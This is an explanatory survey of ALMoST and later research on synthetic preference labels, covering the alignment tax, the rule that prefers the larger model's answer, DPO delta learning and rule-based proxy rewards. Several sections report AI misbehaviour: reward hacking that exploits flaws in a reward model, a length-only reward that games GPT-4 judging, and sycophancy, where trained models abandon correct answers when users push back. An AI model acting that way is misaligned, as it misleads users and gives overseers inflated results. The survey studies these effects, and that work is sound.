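Training a model to please people can damage its other abilities, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Kim and colleagues checked for it with two tests, without giving the models any examples. MMLU consists of about 14,000 four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | MMLU (%) |
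|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-7B base model | 31.3 |
| ALMoST after SFT | 31.5 |
| ALMoST after PPO | 28.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | 40.3 |

Fine-tuning on the simulated conversations did no harm on MMLU. PPO then took away 2.6 points, which is well outside sampling error on a test of this size and amounts to 40% of what the SFT model scored above guessing. The LAMBADA score fell from 72.1% to 65.4%. (The subject breakdown of the MMLU results in Kim and colleagues' paper contains an apparent error that makes the loss look worse. It lists 45.6% for the base model in the social sciences, where a figure of about 34% would fit the total.)

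The comparison with Alpaca is a bigger problem for ALMoST than the alignment tax. Both assistants started from LLaMA-7B, and people preferred ALMoST's answers, but Alpaca's accuracy on MMLU was 11.4 percentage points higher. Training on varied instructions probably taught Alpaca to use what LLaMA already knew when asked a direct question, while ALMoST's chat-style demonstrations did not. It seems unlikely that Alpaca learned that much about law or chemistry from 52,000 examples. Gudibande and colleagues had warned that raters may prefer a model that is less often correct, and this still happened with ALMoST even though it avoided proprietary data.

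Other groups ran into similar losses. *Stabilizing RLHF with Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) describes a model whose win rate against its own SFT version, as judged by GPT-4, dropped significantly on prompts chosen to reveal forgetting. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward model, and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Forgetting seems the more likely cause of the drop in ALMoST's MMLU score, because the reward model plays no part in marking a multiple-choice test.

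Ouyang and colleagues had already mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage to limit such losses, but the ALMoST objective has no term for this. Kim and colleagues instead cite Bai and colleagues' finding that the alignment tax falls mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues left a remedy and a broader evaluation to future work, so their results don't show how the training affected other abilities, such as writing code.

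### What others can rebuild

In November 2025, almost two years after the conference, Kim and colleagues' repository still lacked the trained models and the PPO code. The models' weights do not seem to have appeared anywhere else. The team had used a library called TRLX for PPO and promised a version for Hugging Face's TRL library. The repository does contain the reward model material, the demonstrations and the SFT code, all under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

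A group with four A100 graphics cards, which the scripts assume, can therefore retrain the reward model and the SFT assistant on the original data. It could then check the 87 wins against Alpaca, at least approximately, using a current model as judge. It cannot check the human results directly, because people judged the PPO assistant.

The scripts also start from Llama 2 instead of the original LLaMA models used in the published experiment, and the worked example ranks three configurations instead of five: 13B with the Faithful prompt, 7B with the Faithful prompt, and 7B with one HHH dialogue. The first two differ only in size, and the corresponding LLaMA setups were only seven wins apart against Alpaca, so the labels for that pair rely on a small difference in measured performance. Users also have to correct a small error, because the example generates answers with one HHH dialogue but then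 refers to a file named for three.

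## Later tests of the size rule and other substitutes for human labels

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested the size rule, the part of ALMoST's ranking rule that prefers the larger model's answer, with newer models and mostly without ALMoST's filters. The rule worked as well as an expensive AI judge in some experiments, but in others the models learned little or learned unwanted habits.

### People, AI judges and generators

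A preference label can come from a person or a language model that reads both answers, or from the identity of the models that wrote them.

| Source of the label | Cost | Needs a stronger model? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Highest | No | Inconsistent choices, weakness for confident style |
| AI judge | Cents per prompt | Usually | Favours length, formatting and text like its own |
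| Identity of the generator | Only the cost of generating answers | No | Wrong on individual pairs, rewards any habit that separates the generators |

The case for human labels is that they record what people want, which the other two sources can only predict. Even a small number may help a lot. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on 30% of Anthropic's human comparisons and had it label the rest. To give doubtful pairs little influence, they weighted each new label by 2(σ(d) − 0.5), where d is the gap between the small model's scores for the two answers. A gap of zero gives a weight of 0, one point gives 0.46 and three points give 0.91.

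A larger model trained on these weighted labels did better than one trained entirely on human labels. However, the size of the advantage is uncertain because the two models were compared with different baselines. A reward model judged each one against an SFT version that had also been trained on the labels being tested.

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model produced training labels by choosing between answers according to written principles. These labels replaced human ones for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and in 2023 Google researchers found it about as good as human feedback for summarisation and dialogue.

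Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how developers came to use language models as judges. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the answers, and the recipe pairs the best answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that the scoring cost about $10,000, or four cents per prompt.

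An AI judge reads each pair, so it can notice when the weaker model gave the better answer. But *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing as sources of bias.

Labelling by generator avoids both the fee and the judge's biases. Its best result so far comes from Geng's team.

### Two weak models and a stronger student

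Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced the preference data. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, wrote every chosen answer, and its 1.5B sibling wrote every rejected one. The student then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the notation used for ALMoST's PPO step, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)))

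This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/ρ) in place of the score r. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the student's starting point. The constant β controls how far the student can move from that starting point.

| Preference data for the 8B student | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
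| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |

The size rule matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and switching to those labels barely changed the average. The 0.4-point lead over Tülu 3's data is too small to matter, but matching that data with two small models and no judge is impressive. Qwen 3B averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the student before training, so the student can't have improved just by copying it.

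Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to the "delta", the difference in quality between the two answers. They illustrated this with a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1. The model had learned from DPO to add more headings, and it added far more than any answer in the training data had. The experiment also shows a danger, because the method reinforces a difference between answers whether or not that difference is useful.

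They also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a vector. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' (normalised) vectors. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines between the ideal vector and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The first small step helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · m

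where m measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's existing error. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is about 0.10, so training helps as long as m is below about 0.12.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, m is usually tiny when there are many parameters. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. But language models trained on similar text may not have random errors, and the proof doesn't guarantee improvement when the difference between the teachers reinforces a fault the student already has.

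The size of the quality gap also mattered in practice. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, did harm. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO made the student less likely to produce either. The researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

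ALMoST used the size rule under easier conditions. Its best answers came from a 30B model, so its 7B student could improve by imitation alone, and the method's second step trained it this way. ALMoST used the pairs only to train the reward model. Geng's result is therefore stronger evidence that size labels carry useful information, although it concerns instruction-tuned models, while ALMoST ranked base models, whose answers vary more. The July 2025 version of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* does not cite ALMoST.

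### Reasoning models and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute soon used size-ranked pairs in a major release. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open model family, describes using 200,000 prompts to train the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Training the Olmo model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers had made it worse, but training it to prefer them to Qwen3 0.6B's answers helped. In the 32B Olmo model, this stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. The score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

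The developers chose the size rule here partly because a judge needs a varied pool to choose from, and few open models published their reasoning. For the ordinary "Instruct" models they used both methods. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that the 7B model's data contained 125,000 size-ranked pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that the size-ranked and judged data had "mutually complementary gains", so the developers did not treat the size rule as a full substitute for a judge.

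What a student learns from such pairs is less clear. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues at the American bank Capital One trained an 8B reasoning model on mathematics. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with final answers checked by a program. Replacing the 7B model with larger ones hardly changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved scores in science and programming, which were not in the training data.

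Lee and colleagues then built pairs from a single 4B model and varied which answers were correct. The student's mathematics score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every condition, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO training itself, whatever the labels. In an earlier control experiment with an 8B Llama model, however, Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels lowered the average score from 63.9 to 63.2. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough to show that size labels are correct.

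Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, call model size a "noisy proxy" for the quality of individual answers. They tried to improve the results of the size rule by combining data from several pairs of generators. Training an 8B student on one dataset after another made it worse, and training on all the datasets together did worse than training on the best single one.

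The successful method trained a separate small update to the student for each pair of generators and then merged the updates. With three pairs for reasoning, this raised an 8B model's average by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair. With four pairs for search, it raised the average by 7.3 points, 4.3 more than the best single pair.

Lee and colleagues instead selected pairs by quality. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But they needed a 120-billion-parameter AI judge to find those pairs, and the size rule was meant to remove the need for a judge.

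### When style gives away the label

Curci and colleagues, who work at two Italian companies and the University of Trento, argue that a fixed pair of generators has a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose the chosen model uses some stylistic habit in a share p_c of its answers, and the rejected model in a share p_r. Someone who saw only whether each answer had the habit could guess the label with accuracy

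1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the chosen model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the rejected model 30% of the time, only the chosen answer has them in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. Both or neither have them in 34%, where a guess is right half the time. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when that doesn't decide, therefore matches the label in 63% + 17% = 80% of pairs, as the formula gives. The student can satisfy most of the labels by learning to use bullet points. Doubling the dataset doesn't change how often either model uses them, so the figure stays at 80%.

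Having a judge choose from a large pool weakens this shortcut, because a model with the habit will sometimes write the better answer and sometimes the worse one. Some bias remains if better models share the habit.

The experiments fit this account. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B, a small student, on either the original judged data from many models or size-ranked data from single pairs of models. The judged data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Students from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from the single-pair data.

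Students nevertheless learned to match the single-pair labels more easily, with accuracy about 27 points higher than on the judged data, as one would expect if they were learning to recognise the generator. Length was an obvious clue in some pairs. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's 82% of the time, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo2 pairs had no such length difference, but students trained on them still performed poorly. A simple classifier given only the formatting of answers to mathematics questions could separate chosen from rejected answers well for one pair of generators and perfectly for another.

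The comparison with the judged data changes both the number of generators and the method of ranking. To separate the two, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without using a judge. This improved three of four students compared with single pairs. The largest change was for Gemma2-2B, whose gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four remained well below the results with judged data.

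The researchers ranked the nine models by benchmark scores rather than size, because size stops predicting quality across model families, so this was not a pure test of the size rule. They also tested the students on those benchmarks, among others. The training data did not include the test prompts, but this choice of benchmarks probably favoured generators with the skills under test.

These newer experiments undermine the idea that any sensible pair will work for any student. They don't overturn Geng's results, since Curci and colleagues did not retrain the Tülu 3 model. Geng and colleagues had also matched the results of judged data with a 7B OLMo 2 student, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

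The same reasoning can be applied to ALMoST, although nobody has published such an analysis and what follows is an inference. ALMoST had five configurations, so it did not depend on one pair. But their order never changed: A's answers were always chosen and E's always rejected. Averaging Curci's formula over the ten pairs, a habit that is more common in the higher-ranked configurations predicts the label with accuracy

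1/2 + (4p_A + 2p_B − 2p_D − 4p_E) / 20

C cancels out because it is chosen twice and rejected twice. Suppose A, the only configuration with the Faithful prompt, writes numbered lists in 90% of its answers and the others do so in 30%. This habit then predicts 80% of the labels in the four pairs that include A, 50% in the other six, and 62% overall. Mixing five configurations therefore weakens the clue but doesn't remove it. A reward model that recognised A's style perfectly, and used no other information, would get 70% of the unfiltered labels right.

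ALMoST's reward model evidently learned more than how to recognise the generators of its training data, because it also predicted human choices between answers from an Anthropic model that was not used in its training. People may also want some of the style that the Faithful prompt produces. ALMoST's synthetic data is public, so anyone could run the formatting test on it to measure how much of the ranking can be predicted from style alone.

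### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

A student model can pick up a habit even when no single preference pair shows it. Blank and colleagues, from Stanford and Columbia, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer, then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?". The 7B Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

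Most of the increase came from the size-ranked data. Training on that data alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged data alone produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When the researchers reversed the labels, the student's rate fell to 0.6%, well below its starting point. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so reversing the labels caused the difference.

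Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of generators and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They also repeated the experiment with Tülu 3. Training on its original judged data had slightly reduced sycophancy, but training on size-ranked answers to the same prompts more than doubled it.

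Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found no case of a model giving in to a user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was usually the rejected one. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most suspicious from the model's internal activations did not reduce sycophancy. A keyword or length filter like ALMoST's would be even less likely to catch the problem.

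Developers can guard against this by testing the generators before using them. If the larger model is much more sycophantic, they can choose another pair or use a judge with a varied pool. This only works for faults they think to measure. Blank and colleagues found the effect with DPO and six related methods, all of which train the student directly on the preference data. It is unknown whether the effect also passes through a separate reward model, as used in ALMoST.

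### A reward without preference pairs

Two of ALMoST's authors went on to try a reward whose every ingredient is visible. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote a formula in place of a trained reward model. For open-ended questions, the reward is

(words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are distinct) × (relevance to the question)

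Together, the first two factors roughly equal the number of distinct three-word sequences in an answer, so doubling its length through repetition doesn't raise the score. An existing search model measures relevance. For questions with a definite answer, the formula drops length and instead rewards similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4, a proprietary model, sorted the questions into the two types. The method therefore needs reference answers but no preference pairs.

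Kim and Seo trained assistants with PPO on this reward and evaluated them with a strong 34B reward model. When they rewarded length alone, the 34B model's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, even though the length reward kept rising. With the full formula, the scores rose almost throughout training.

The length-only assistant gives another reason to trust ALMoST's human evaluation over its GPT-4 evaluation. On the Vicuna Questions, with GPT-4 as judge, its win rate against its own SFT model was 67.5%, but its score on MT-Bench, a harder test, fell from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 10. A model can thus do well with GPT-4 on the questions used for ALMoST by learning little except to write more.

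An assistant trained with the full formula as its reward reached 76.9% on the Vicuna Questions, compared with 73.8% for one trained with UltraRM-13B, a reward model built from human and AI preferences. The formula also did better on MT-Bench but worse on AlpacaEval. On a standard test of reward models, Kim and Seo found that it picked the preferred answer in only 59.5% of pairs, against UltraRM's 70.6%. Accuracy on preference pairs poorly predicted which reward would train the better assistant, so ALMoST's 65.2% accuracy on human comparisons is weak evidence about the quality of the assistant it produced.
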